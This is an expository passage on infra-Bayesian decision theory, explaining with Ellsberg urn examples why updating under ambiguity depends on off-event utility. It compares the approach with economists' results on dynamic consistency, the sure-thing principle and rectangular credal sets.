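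In the urn example, updating in two steps gives the same result as updating once. Suppose that yellow would have paid 0.5 and red would have paid 1, and that the agent first learns that the marble is not yellow. It then values the remaining payoffs at [f(red) + 2 × min(0.5, f(blue))]/2. Next it learns that the marble is not red. It sets f(red) to 1, subtracts the value at f(blue) = 0, which is 0.5, and divides by 1 − 0.5 to get 2 × min(0.5, f(blue)). If it instead learns at once that the marble is blue, it starts from 1/3 + (2/3) × min(0.5, f(blue)), subtracts 1/3 and divides by 1/3, which also gives 2 × min(0.5, f(blue)).

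If g changes between the two updates, a single update can still give the same result, but only if its off-event utility combines the two g's. Outcomes that the first piece of evidence ruled out keep their utilities from the first g, and outcomes that only the second piece ruled out get theirs from the second g. In the version for policies, the agent combines its off-history policies similarly, using one for departures from the first observed history and the other for departures after it.

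### Why the updated agent agrees with its plan

Kosoy and Appel's dynamic consistency theorem concerns two policies that differ only in what they do after an observed history. Suppose the agent updates on that history, using its actual utility function as g and the policies' shared behavior elsewhere as its off-history policy. If the agent then prefers one continuation, the policy containing it also had the higher worst-case expected utility at the start. If the agent is indifferent between the continuations, the policies had equal worst-case expected utility at the start.

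The proof starts by rearranging the update formula:

h(f; g) = h(0; g) + [h(1; g) − h(0; g)] × (h | g)(f)

This resembles the Bayesian rule that splits an expected utility into a part from outside E and a part equal to P(E) times the expectation given E. For policies, the corresponding equation is

value of the whole policy = constant + factor × updated value of the continuation

When g is the agent's utility function, the left side is the value the agent originally used to rank its policies. The constant and the factor depend on g, the observed history and the off-history policy, but not on the continuation, and the factor is positive whenever normalization works. A continuation with a higher updated value therefore gives the policy a higher original value.

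In the urn with c = 3/4, the constant is 0 and the factor is (1 + 2c)/3 = 5/6. After the update, betting on red has value 2/5 and betting on blue has value 3/5. Multiplying these by 5/6 gives 1/3 and 1/2, the two plans' guarantees before the draw.

The proof is short because the update was designed to preserve the plan's own ranking. Most of the mathematical work is in showing that the update produces another valid belief. Kosoy and Appel prove that an updated infradistribution is an infradistribution, and that an updated belief function still meets the conditions for a hypothesis, as long as normalization doesn't fail. The agent can therefore apply the same rule to the next observation. Updating a credal set by this rule may not produce another credal set, as in the urn example.

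The theorem holds only if g matches the utility the agent would actually have got. If a yellow marble would have given the agent a utility of 3/4 but the agent updates with g = 0, it bets on red. Its policy then guarantees only 1/3, although a bet on blue would have guaranteed 1/2.

Nor does the theorem guarantee that the agent's overall plan is a good one, because it compares only policies that agree off the observed history. The urn with two buttons has four plans:

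| Button if yellow | Bet if not yellow | Guaranteed expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| worth 0.4 | red | 1/3 |
| worth 0.4 | blue | 4/15 |
| worth 0.6 | red | 1/3 |
| worth 0.6 | blue | 2/5 |

Suppose the agent has already settled on the first plan. If the marble is not yellow, the agent updates with c = 0.4 and confirms its bet on red. If the marble is yellow, the agent still has to count the bet on red it would have made otherwise. The worst case for that bet is an urn with no yellow marbles, where the buttons have no effect, so the guarantee is 1/3 whichever button the agent chooses. The agent is therefore indifferent between the buttons before normalization, and normalization fails. It has no reason to change its plan in either branch, even though the last plan guarantees more.

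The update has no rule that breaks ties in favor of the larger payoff. Such a rule would make the agent switch to the better button, so with c = 0.6 it would switch to blue. To find the best plan, the agent has to compare complete policies, including what they do in branches it may never reach.

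## Can utilities change which hypotheses the evidence favours?

When an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over several credal sets, evidence should shift weight toward the sets that predicted it well. Kosoy and Appel proved a counterpart of Bayes' theorem in which this shift can depend on the agent's utility function.

### Bayes' theorem with a different factor

A Bayesian multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence E, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. An infra-Bayesian agent does the same with a different factor:

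P^g(E) = h(1; g) − h(0; g)

Here h is the worst-case expectation under the hypothesis, and g is the off-event utility. The factor is the amount by which the worst-case value rises if everything in E goes from being worth 0 to being worth 1, while the outcomes outside E stay at g. It is also the number by which the agent divides when it normalizes. The agent updates each hypothesis separately, then averages the results using the new weights:

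new weight = (prior weight × P^g(E)) / (sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

The proof starts from the value of an option under the whole prior, which is the weighted average of its worst-case values under the separate hypotheses. Subtracting the value of getting 0 everywhere in E therefore gives a weighted average of differences, one per hypothesis. By the update formula, each difference equals that hypothesis's factor times its updated value for the option. Normalizing the total gives the new weights.

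For a single probability distribution, g cancels and the factor is P(E). When every hypothesis is a single distribution, the theorem reduces to Bayes' theorem. Aryal and colleagues used this special case to check their software.

Kosoy and Appel also distinguish two ways of combining hypotheses. A classical mixture is a weighted average of the hypotheses. A Knightian mixture is the union of their sets, and the agent judges each option by the worst case in the union. Their theorem is about classical mixtures, since a Knightian mixture has no weights for the evidence to change. They have a more general formula for an agent that is unsure which prior to use and lets Murphy pick the weights from a set. In that formula, the utilities from outside E no longer cancel between hypotheses, so a single factor for each hypothesis isn't enough.

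### Two urns

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two urns. The ambiguous urn is Ellsberg's, and the precise urn contains one third marbles of each color. A marble is drawn from the chosen urn, and the agent learns that it is not yellow. The agent would have received utility c if the marble had been yellow.

The precise urn's factor is 2/3 whatever c is. The ambiguous urn's factor is (1 + 2c)/3, which was the divisor in its update in the previous section. With equal prior weights, the ambiguous urn's new weight is (1 + 2c)/(3 + 2c).

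| Payoff c if yellow | Factor, ambiguous urn | Factor, precise urn | New weight of the ambiguous urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/7 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/5 |

Even though the agent knows that the marble isn't yellow, the payoff it would have received for yellow determines which urn gains weight. The observation counts against the ambiguous urn if that payoff would have been 0, and in its favor if it would have been 1.

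These weights can affect what the agent does. Suppose that, if the marble is not yellow, the agent bets on which urn the coin chose and gets 1 if it is right. After the update, the value of betting on an urn equals that urn's weight, so the agent bets on the precise urn when c = 0 and on the ambiguous urn when c = 1. The guarantees before the coin toss give the same advice:

| Bet if the marble is not yellow | Guaranteed expected utility, c = 0 | Guaranteed expected utility, c = 1 |
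|---|---|---|
| on the ambiguous urn | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| on the precise urn | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The bet on the ambiguous urn is attractive at c = 1 because it is a hedge. If the coin chose that urn, a red or blue marble wins the bet and a yellow one pays 1 anyway, so the agent gets 1 whatever the proportions are. If the agent bets on the precise urn instead and the coin chose the ambiguous one, the agent gets 1 only when the marble is yellow, and the urn may hold no yellow marbles. The agent can therefore have a reason to bet on the ambiguous urn without considering it more probable.

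### How far utilities can move the weights

For a credal set, the factor has a simple form if every outcome outside E is worth the same amount c:

P^g(E) = (1 − c) × (lowest probability of E) + c × (highest probability of E)

In the ambiguous urn, the probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1. If the outcomes outside E have different utilities, the formula does not apply, but the factor still lies between the lowest and highest probabilities of E.

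Utilities therefore have no effect on a credal set's factor when all its distributions assign the evidence the same probability. In the coin game, COPY and REVERSE HEADS both gave heads a probability of one half, so the factor for heads is one half under any utility function. When the probabilities differ, utilities can reverse the direction of the evidence only if the rival's factor can fall inside the range. A rival urn that gave "not yellow" a probability below 1/3 would lose weight to the ambiguous urn whatever the payoff for yellow.

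The factor is also unlike a probability because it need not be additive. In the ambiguous urn example, when the ruled-out outcomes are worth 0, the factor is 0 for blue and 0 for yellow, but 2/3 for "blue or yellow". When they are worth 1, it is 2/3 for all three events, so the factors for blue and yellow add up to twice the factor for "blue or yellow".

### What is at stake

Kosoy and Appel consider the factor similar to a probability when g is 0. For other values of g, they prefer to read it as a "caring-measure", a measure of how much is at stake in E for an agent that knows what happens outside E. The factor is the gap between the best and the worst that E could still offer against Murphy. On this reading, the ambiguous urn gains weight at c = 1 because more of what the agent can still win or lose depends on that urn.

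A hypothesis gets a factor of 0 and drops out if the payoffs for the observed outcome cannot change its worst-case value. Suppose a third urn might hold any mixture of the three colors. Its worst-case value is the lowest of the payoffs for red, blue and yellow, so its factor for "not yellow" is c. If c = 0, the worst case is an urn full of yellow marbles, and no payoff on red or blue can improve it. Drawing a single marble that isn't yellow then eliminates the hypothesis, even though it includes urns with no yellow marbles, for which that observation was certain. If c = 1, the factor is 1, and the hypothesis gains weight relative to any rival under which the evidence had a probability below 1.

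If this urn were the agent's only hypothesis, normalization would fail at c = 0. If the prior contains several hypotheses, the agent can discard the urn and continue with the others, as long as at least one of them has a factor above 0. Kosoy and Appel conclude that a fairly broad prior protects the agent from giving up when nothing it does seems to matter.

*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, a blog post, gives a different interpretation of the effect of caring. In its example, someone looking for a phone in a dark room has two bell-shaped distributions for where it might be, and sees a blinking red light. With g = 0, the update looks much like Bayes' rule applied to each distribution, but with g = 1, the distribution that predicted the light badly gains weight. The post compares this to a very cautious search that never rules out the phone being at the other end of the room. It also warns that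 noise might badly disturb such updates.

That interpretation doesn't fit the worst-case rule. The two distributions in the example belong to one set and have no prior weights. The term that grows measures how much probability each distribution gave to not seeing the light. In Kosoy and Appel's update, this term goes into the constant, so the distribution that gave the light a low probability is rarely the worst case and tends to have less influence on the choice. If the two distributions were rival hypotheses with prior weights, their factors would be ordinary probabilities and g would make no difference.

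### The meteor

A commenter on Diffractor and Vanessa's introductory post asked whether an agent could ignore some dangers, such as a meteor that might crash through the ceiling at any moment while the agent is learning which of several slot machines to play. Appel replied that the theory does something similar. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.95 to the hypothesis that the game works normally and 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including the meteor. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is death whatever the agent does, so the hypothesis adds the same amount to every option's score and doesn't affect the choice. For the same reason, the agent would ignore a meteor that was certain to make everything wonderful forever.

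A hypothesis can become irrelevant in this way without having a factor of 0. Suppose it assigns probability 1 to a meteor killing the agent at midnight, and definite probabilities to everything before then. Evidence raises and lowers its weight by Bayes' rule, but the hypothesis never affects the agent's choices.

The commenter objected that a meteor might not make all actions equally good. The agent could still enjoy its last hours or say tearful goodbyes, and an agent that plans for the worst case would then spend a lot of time on goodbyes. Appel agreed that this would happen under full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor, but not if the meteor hypothesis had a small prior weight. These illustrative numbers show the difference:

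| Option | Utility if the game is normal | Worst case with the meteor | Lower of the two | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.570 |
| Say goodbyes all day | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.098 |
| Call parents, then play | 0.599 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.572 |

With the weights, the agent spends almost all its time playing, but it calls its parents first. Appel gave the call as an example of something the meteor hypothesis could still make worthwhile, because the agent loses so little by calling if the game is normal. So a hypothesis under which actions matter slightly keeps an influence proportional to its weight and to the difference that the actions make.

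This reply works less well when the unlikely hypothesis has high stakes. Another commenter imagined an adversary that could do more harm with more energy, which might give the agent a reason to burn energy so the adversary couldn't use it. Appel answered that the agent would act normally if the loss from burning energy in the normal world exceeded the gain in the hostile world, after multiplying each by its world's weight. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, the gain can't exceed 1. A hostile hypothesis with a weight of 0.05 therefore can't justify a loss of more than about 0.053 in a normal world with a weight of 0.95. This limits the influence of improbable disasters, but an agent might still give up 5% of the utility scale to guard against one.

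### Gaining weight either way

Interpreting the factor as a stake explains why it depends on utility, but it also means the weights don't reliably indicate which hypothesis the evidence supports. Infra-Bayesian weights don't obey the Bayesian rule that an observation can raise a hypothesis's probability only if the opposite observation would have lowered it. Suppose the agent in the two-urn example learns whether the marble is yellow, and the outcomes ruled out by either answer would all have been worth u.

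| Utility u of the ruled-out outcomes | Ambiguous urn's weight after "not yellow" | Ambiguous urn's weight after "yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3/7 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 5/9 | 3/5 |

The ambiguous urn starts with a weight of 1/2. If u = 3/4, it gains weight whether or not the marble is yellow, and if u = 1/4, it loses weight either way. The agent can predict the direction of the change before it sees the marble, so the change can't be a response to the marble's colour.

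The agent's updated set still shows how well each urn predicted the evidence, because each measure's weights remain in proportion to the probabilities it gave. The probability of "not yellow" is 2/3 for the precise urn and anywhere from 1/3 to 1 for the ambiguous one. Applying Bayes' rule to the coin toss then gives the ambiguous urn a probability between 1/3 and 3/5, the same limits as in the first table, where c ran from 0 to 1. The evidence and the prior determine this range, and the utility of a yellow marble determines which point in it the agent uses as the weight.

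## Which assumptions force the update to depend on utility?

The agent in the urn example has to know what a yellow marble would have paid because it sticks to its plan and its plans violate the sure-thing principle. This principle is one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility in 1954. It requires that if two plans have the same outcomes outside an event, their ranking does not depend on what those outcomes are. Any agent that violates the principle and still follows its plans has to consider its utility outside the event, whether or not it uses a-measures or worst cases.

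### A proof in three steps

Let f and h each assign utilities to the outcomes in an event E, and let (f, g) be the plan that yields f inside E and g outside it. Suppose an agent prefers (f, g) to (h, g) before it sees any evidence. Let g′ be any other assignment of utilities outside E.

1. By dynamic consistency, the agent prefers f to h after learning E, if it would otherwise have got g.
2. By consequentialism, it also prefers f to h after learning E if it would otherwise have got g′.
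3. By dynamic consistency again, it preferred (f, g′) to (h, g′) at the start.

The ranking is therefore the same for g and g′, which is the sure-thing principle for E.

The proof needs a strong form of dynamic consistency, in which the agent ranks plans the same way before and after the evidence, including ties. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2023) uses this form. *Consequentialism and Dynamic Consistency in Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Asano and Kojima, 2018) defines a weaker one, which requires only that a plan at least as good as another beforehand is still at least as good afterward. An agent that became indifferent between all its options after seeing any evidence would satisfy the weaker form, whatever its original preferences.

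The worst-case agent's preferences in Ellsberg's urn violate the principle when E is "not yellow", because the payoff for yellow decides whether the agent prefers to bet on red or on blue. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, draw two decision trees, one where yellow pays nothing and one where it pays 1. The trees are identical after "not yellow", so an agent that reasons backward from the end of the tree must pick the same color in both. They conclude that no theory of such agents can reproduce Ellsberg's choices here.

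An agent can always keep dynamic consistency by giving up consequentialism. After learning E, it then ranks f above h exactly when it ranked (f, g) above (h, g) at the start. Hanany and Klibanoff attribute this rule to the economists Machina and Schmeidler, who used it in 1992. The infra-Bayesian update gives the same ranking. The economist Siniscalchi, quoted by Savochkin and colleagues, wrote that a modeler "can essentially pick any two out of three ingredients": consequentialism, dynamic consistency and full generality in how agents respond to unknown probabilities.

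### What Ghirardato and Epstein and Le Breton proved

In *Revisiting Savage in a Conditional World* (2002), Ghirardato proved that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply the sure-thing principle. According to Lapied and Toquebeuf, Ghirardato regarded this result as part of the "folk wisdom" of decision theory. Combined with some other standard axioms, the two requirements also imply expected utility and Bayes' rule.

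One assumption behind the result is that the requirements hold for every event the agent might learn. Lapied and Toquebeuf point out that the sure-thing principle need not hold for every event if the agent knows in advance what it will observe and when. If the agent will only learn whether the marble is yellow, the proof establishes the principle for "yellow" and "not yellow" but not for "red".

The other assumption, called reduction, is that the agent cares only about the utility a plan yields in each outcome, not about the order in which it learns things. *Conditional preferences and updating* (Wang, 2003) drops this assumption. Its agents rank consumption plans paired with schedules of information, so two plans with the same payoffs can differ in value if information arrives at different times. Such an agent could value a bet on "blue or yellow" at 2/3 if it learns nothing until the end,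 but at less if it will first learn whether the marble is yellow. Dropping reduction allows both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, but the agent still can't make Ellsberg's choices when it learns whether the marble is yellow before betting.

Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, proved a result that looks like a bigger threat to infra-Bayesianism, because it doesn't assume consequentialism. According to Hanany and Klibanoff, the agent updates by Machina and Schmeidler's rule, which depends on g. Its preferences before and after the evidence satisfy all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle. Epstein and Le Breton show that the agent must then choose between bets as if it had a single probability distribution. According to Wang's summary of the result, the agent's updating rule must also be Bayesian.

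An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this conclusion because its updated preferences can violate another of Savage's axioms, that the size of the prize does not affect which of two events you would rather bet on. Suppose yellow would have paid 0.4 and the agent learns that the marble is not yellow. Under the formula for the updated urn, a bet that pays 1 is worth 0.56 on red and 0.44 on blue. A bet that pays only 0.5 is worth 0.28 on red and still 0.44 on blue. The agent therefore bets on red when the prize is 1 and on blue when it is 0.5, so its choices don't reveal which color it considers more likely.

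Hanany and Klibanoff prove a related result about agents whose updated beliefs must be credal sets. No update rule for such agents can always keep the chosen plan best and strictly better than the alternatives it strictly beat before the update, even if the rule can depend on g and on the available options. Every such rule fails in the urn example if yellow would have paid 0.4 and the agent can divide its stake. The best plan then puts exactly 0.4 on blue and the rest on red. But for any credal set over red and blue, the same distribution is worst for every share on blue below one half, so the worst-case value changes at a constant rate in that range, and 0.4 can't be the only best share. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this problem by attaching constants to the measures.

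### Which decision rules need the off-event utility?

Neither theorem refers to worst cases, so other decision rules may need g too. This table shows how six rules rank a bet on red and a bet on blue in Ellsberg's urn, when the bet takes effect only if the marble is not yellow:

| Decision rule | Preferred bet if yellow pays 0 | Preferred bet if yellow pays the full prize |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with one distribution | the more probable color | the same color |
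| Worst case | red | blue |
| Best case | blue | red |
| Smooth ambiguity, with a logarithm | red | blue |
| Minimax regret | tie | tie |
| Unanimity | no ranking | no ranking |

Under the best-case rule, the agent chooses the plan with the greatest maximum expected utility over the set. If yellow pays c, a bet on red is worth up to 1/3 + 2c/3, while a bet on blue is worth up to 2/3. The agent therefore prefers red only when c is above one half, which is the reverse of the worst-case agent's preference. Since the dependence on g also appears under the best-case rule, it doesn't come from pessimism.

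It also doesn't require an agent that looks only at extremes. In the smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji introduced in 2005, the agent assigns probabilities to the distributions themselves. For each distribution μ, it calculates the plan's expected utility and applies an increasing function φ to the result. Then it averages over the distributions:

V(plan) = average over μ of φ(expected utility of the plan under μ)

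If φ is a straight line, the agent maximizes ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes plans whose expected utility varies from one distribution to another.

Savochkin and colleagues apply the model to the urn, with a prize of 100, φ(x) = ln(1 + x), and every proportion of blue to yellow equally likely. If yellow also pays 100, betting on blue has a value of 4.21 and betting on red 4.17, so the agent plans to bet on blue. Suppose it then learns that the marble is not yellow and applies Bayes' rule to each distribution, without changing the weights it gives them. Betting on blue now has a value of 3.69 and betting on red 3.98, so the agent switches to red. An agent that foresees this switch would pay a small amount not to learn whether the marble is yellow.

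Any way of updating that removes the conflict must take the payoff for yellow into account. If yellow pays nothing, the same formula gives the plan to bet on red a value of 3.54 and the plan to bet on blue a value of 3.28. An agent that follows its plans therefore has to bet on red in this case and on blue in the other.

Savochkin and colleagues also find when a smooth ambiguity agent can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism for a given event and its complement. Their theorem covers strictly concave φ and events that each contain at least two possible outcomes. The agent can satisfy both if there is no ambiguity about the probability of the event, or if none remains after the agent learns whether the event happened. Otherwise φ must be exponential, and the agent's ranking of options inside each event must not depend on how probable that event is. They describe these conditions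 as narrower than one would hope.

### Rules in which g cancels

A plan's regret under a given distribution is the best available plan's expected utility minus its own. An agent using minimax regret chooses the plan whose largest regret over the set of distributions is smallest. If all the available plans agree outside E, outcomes there add the same amount to each plan's expected utility under any one distribution. That amount cancels in the subtraction, so g has no effect.

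In the urn, the largest regret is 1/3 for both bets. It occurs for red if there are no yellow marbles, and for blue if there are no blue marbles. The bets therefore tie regardless of what yellow pays. Conditioning each distribution separately would raise the largest regret for blue to 1 and leave the one for red at 1/3, so the agent would prefer red. To preserve the tie, the agent has to remember how probable the evidence was under each distribution, but it doesn't need g. However, if the agent would also have had a choice to make after a yellow marble, any regret from that choice adds to the total and can affect the ranking. Regret also depends on which plans are available, so adding an option can change how the agent ranks the others.

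The unanimity rule, which the economist Truman Bewley developed, needs neither g nor the probability of the evidence. An agent that uses it prefers one plan to another only if every distribution in its set favors that plan. For a single distribution P,

expected utility of (f, g) − expected utility of (h, g) = P(E) × (expected f, given E − expected h, given E)

The contribution from g cancels, and multiplying by a positive P(E) doesn't change the sign. So all the distributions favor (f, g) over (h, g) exactly when all the conditional distributions favor f over h. Prior-by-prior conditioning is therefore dynamically consistent. Faro and Lefort give this proof in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) and note that Bewley, as well as Epstein and Le Breton, had already discussed the result as a kind of "folk theorem".

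Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, relate the difference between the unanimity rule and the worst-case rule to an ordering by the statistician Peter Walley. In terms of utility, the unanimity rule takes the difference between two plans' expected utilities under each distribution, then finds the lowest difference. The worst-case rule finds each plan's lowest expected utility, then compares the two. These two minimums may come from different distributions, so the contribution from g need not cancel. Walley showed that conditioning is the only right way to update if the agent compares plans within each distribution.

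The drawback of the unanimity rule is that it leaves many plans unranked. In the urn, red is the better bet under some distributions and blue under others, both before and after the agent learns that the marble is not yellow. In the coin game, always saying "tails" is better in REVERSE HEADS and matching the coin is better in COPY. The rule permits both plans, so the agent may choose one that guarantees 0.25 when it could have guaranteed 0.5.

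An agent that has to act can use another rule when the distributions disagree. In Faro and Lefort's theory, an agent uses unanimity for choices it can justify to anyone, and it uses the worst-case rule with prior-by-prior conditioning for all other choices. Faro and Lefort accept that the agent's choices under the worst-case rule may depart from its earlier plan.

### Rectangular sets

A worst-case agent can also rank its plans completely and still ignore g when choosing, if its credal set has the right shape. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, worked out the condition for agents that know in advance what kind of information they will receive at each time. Any distribution that gives both E and its complement a positive probability has three parts:

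- the probability p of E
- a conditional distribution for the outcomes inside E
- a conditional distribution for the outcomes outside E

A credal set is rectangular with respect to E if combining parts from different members of the set always produces a distribution that is also in the set. The set then contains no information about which parts go together.

The expected utility of a plan under one distribution is p times its expected utility inside E plus (1 − p) times its expected utility outside E. If the set is rectangular, Murphy can choose the three parts independently. Neither p nor 1 − p is negative, so Murphy does best to choose the worst conditional distribution on each side, whatever p is. Let F be the plan's worst-case value inside E, and G its worst-case value outside. The value of the plan is then

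min over p of [pF + (1 − p)G]

Two plans with the same G can have different worst-case values inside E, say F for the first and a lower value F′ for the second. If p is never 0, pF′ + (1 − p)G is less than pF + (1 − p)G for every p in the range, so the second plan's minimum is lower too. This holds for any G, so the ranking of plans that differ only inside E doesn't depend on g. Prior-by-prior conditioning gives the same ranking, because F and F′ are the plans' worst-case values over the conditional distributions.

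Epstein and Schneider also prove the converse. If an agent uses the worst-case rule at every stage, satisfies consequentialism and gives every possible observation a positive probability, it is dynamically consistent only if its set of distributions is rectangular and it conditions each one separately.

The numerical values after an infra-Bayesian update may still depend on g. Suppose that p can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Putting the formula for the plan's value into the infra-Bayesian update gives these values:

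| Worst-case value outside E (G) | Updated value if F = 0.25 | Updated value if F = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The second option is better in every row, although its value changes. If the agent knows p exactly, g has no effect, because the update subtracts (1 − p)G and divides by p, which leaves F.

### When the conditions fail

Knowing the probability of the evidence isn't enough to remove the dependence on utility if the set isn't rectangular. In the coin game, the agent knows that heads has a probability of one half, but the same environment governs the rewards on heads and on tails, so the set is not rectangular and the agent still needs g. In the urn, the probability of "not yellow" and the conditional probability of blue are not independent, because replacing yellow marbles with blue ones raises both.

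Epstein and Schneider point out that the same set can be rectangular for one question but not for another. If the agent will learn whether the marble is red, the set is rectangular, because the agent knows the probability of red and, if the marble is not red, blue can have any conditional probability from 0 to 1. An agent that learns the marble is not red can therefore ignore the payoff for red, but one that instead asks about yellow and learns the marble is not yellow must still consider the payoff for yellow.

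If p can be 0, g can still determine whether the agent prefers one plan to another. Take the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0, with nothing known about the others. Its set is rectangular with respect to the first bit, but the probability that this bit is 1 can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose a 0 would give the agent a utility of 0.3, while a 1 would let it choose between a sure 0.5 and a sure 0.8. Both plans guarantee only 0.3, because the first bit may be certain to be 0. If a 0 would instead give the agent 0.6, choosing the sure 0.5 guarantees 0.5 and choosing the sure 0.8 guarantees 0.6, so the agent prefers the sure 0.8.

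In this example, g can turn a preference into a tie but can't reverse it. Prior-by-prior conditioning always chooses 0.8, which is consistent with one of the best plans. More generally, Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set is rectangular, at least one of the best original plans is still best after conditioning. If every distribution also gives every observation a positive probability, all of them are still best.

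The agent can also ignore g without full rectangularity if all the distributions have the same conditional probabilities given E and none gives E a probability of 0. Each option then has a single expected utility given E. Choosing an option with a higher value raises the plan's expected utility under every distribution, so it raises the worst case too. The agent can therefore rank its options after E by ordinary expected utility.

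Evidence about how someone filled the urn comes close to this case. If the agent learns the exact number of blue marbles, it knows the probability of every color. But it may have no idea how probable each number was, and may be unable to rule out a probability of 0, so ties are again possible. *Beliefs and Dynamic Consistency* similarly concludes that models such as the worst-case rule satisfy a weak form of dynamic consistency when the information only makes the agent's knowledge more precise. It gives the example of news about the proportions in Ellsberg's urn.

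### A prior over rectangular sets

An infra-Bayesian agent usually has several hypotheses, and the update can depend on utility even if each one is rectangular. Suppose a fair coin chooses between two hypotheses. The evidence has a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 under the first and exactly 0.6 under the second. If the agent sees the evidence, it then bets on which hypothesis the coin chose. Otherwise, it gets a payoff of c.

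The previous section's formula gives the first hypothesis a factor of 0.4 + 0.4c and the second a factor of 0.6. With equal prior weights, the agent bets on the second hypothesis if c is below 0.5 and on the first if c is above 0.5. Each set is rectangular, but the combined set that includes the coin is not, because a distribution in it that makes the evidence more probable also makes the first hypothesis more probable given the evidence. The agent could ignore g in all its choices only if the set for its beliefs as a whole were rectangular.

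### What rectangularity costs in the urn

An agent can make any credal set rectangular by adding the missing combinations of marginal and conditional probabilities. In the original set for Ellsberg's urn, the probability of "not yellow" (1/3 to 1) and the conditional probability of blue given "not yellow" (0 to 2/3) rise together, so the conditional probability is 0 only when "not yellow" has a probability of 1/3. The rectangular set allows every combination, including one in which "not yellow" has a probability of 1 and blue has a conditional probability of 0, so the marble is certainly red.

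The agent started out knowing that red has a probability of exactly 1/3. In the new set, the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1.

| Winning colors | Worst case in the original set | Worst case in the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| blue | 0 | 0 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| blue or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

The worst-case probability of "blue or yellow" falls from 2/3 to 0, and the agent now prefers "red or yellow". It can follow its plan without considering what yellow would have paid, because it plans to bet on red in either case. But it has lost one of the two preferences that Ellsberg's example was meant to explain, as well as its knowledge that "blue or yellow" has probability 2/3.

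The preference also reverses with less extreme proportions. Epstein and Schneider's version limits the probability of blue to between 1/6 and 1/2. Making that set rectangular lowers the worst case for "blue or yellow" from 2/3 to 4/9, which is below the worst case for "red or yellow", which stays at 1/2.

Epstein and Schneider distinguish the distributions that an agent considers possible from the set it uses to make decisions. On their view, the agent need not believe that the marble could be certain to be red. The set used for decisions is the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one, and it also reflects the agent's backward reasoning from its later choices. This distinction makes the added distributions less strange, but it doesn't restore the preference for "blue or yellow". They regard the original preference as intuitive and conclude that dynamic consistency may be problematic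 in settings like the urn.

They find it much more natural when the uncertainty arises separately at each step. In one of their examples, a quantity goes up or down by 1 in each period. The agent knows only that the probability of going up lies in some interval around one half and may differ between periods. The probability in one period doesn't constrain the probability in any other, so the set is rectangular from the start and using it discards no knowledge. In the urn, by contrast, the number of blue marbles determines the number of yellow ones, and the agent can ignore the payoff for yellow only by ignoring that connection.

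## How have economists and statisticians dealt with the same problem?

Economists put an off-event utility into an update rule 27 years before infra-Bayesianism. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, defined a family of rules called f-Bayesian, one for each plan f. To compare two options after learning E, the agent completes each one by supposing that it would have got whatever f gives if E had not happened. It then ranks the options by which completed plan it preferred before learning E. The plan f plays the role of g, but it is part of the rule, so the agent uses the same f in every decision, whatever it would really have got.

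### A fixed guess about the other branch

Two versions are especially simple. In one, f pays the worst possible outcome, with a utility of 0, and in the other it pays the best, with a utility of 1. Let v(X) be the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives to X. If f pays 0, the updated value of a bet on X is

v(X and E) / v(E)

If f pays 1, it is

[v((X and E) or not E) − v(not E)] / [1 − v(not E)]

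In Ellsberg's urn, E is "not yellow". The lowest probability is 1/3 for red, 0 for blue and 1/3 for "not yellow", so the first formula gives red a value of 1 and blue a value of 0. The lowest probability is 1/3 for "red or yellow", 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 0 for yellow, so the second formula gives red 1/3 and blue 2/3. The infra-Bayesian update gave the same values as the first formula when yellow would have paid c = 0, and the same values as the second when yellow would have paid c = 1.

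The formula for f = 1 is the Dempster–Shafer rule, from the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence. Gilboa and Schmeidler interpreted it as pessimistic, because the agent reacts to the evidence as if it had just lost the best possible outcome. They also showed that the rule coincides with a maximum likelihood rule for agents whose beliefs fit both theories. Under the maximum likelihood rule, the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to them. In the urn example, the agent keeps the distribution with no yellow marbles.

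For other credal sets, the infra-Bayesian update with g = 1 can give a different answer from maximizing likelihood. In the red light example, environment A gave the light a probability of 0.5 and B gave it 0.01. An agent that maximizes likelihood discards B and values the left button at 1. An agent that uses the infra-Bayesian update with g = 1 values it at 0.98, because B still has a slight influence.

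Even prior-by-prior conditioning supplies a payoff for the case where the observed event E doesn't happen, though less obviously. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) derives the rule from axioms about preferences. Under the crucial axiom, if an option is worth x after E, then a plan that gives the option if E happens and pays x otherwise was also worth x at the start. For a bet on red, x is 1/3, and for a bet on blue, x is 0. The agent therefore compares two plans that pay different amounts for a yellow marble, although the actual bets pay the same amount for yellow.

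| Rule | Assumed payoff for yellow | Value of red | Value of blue |
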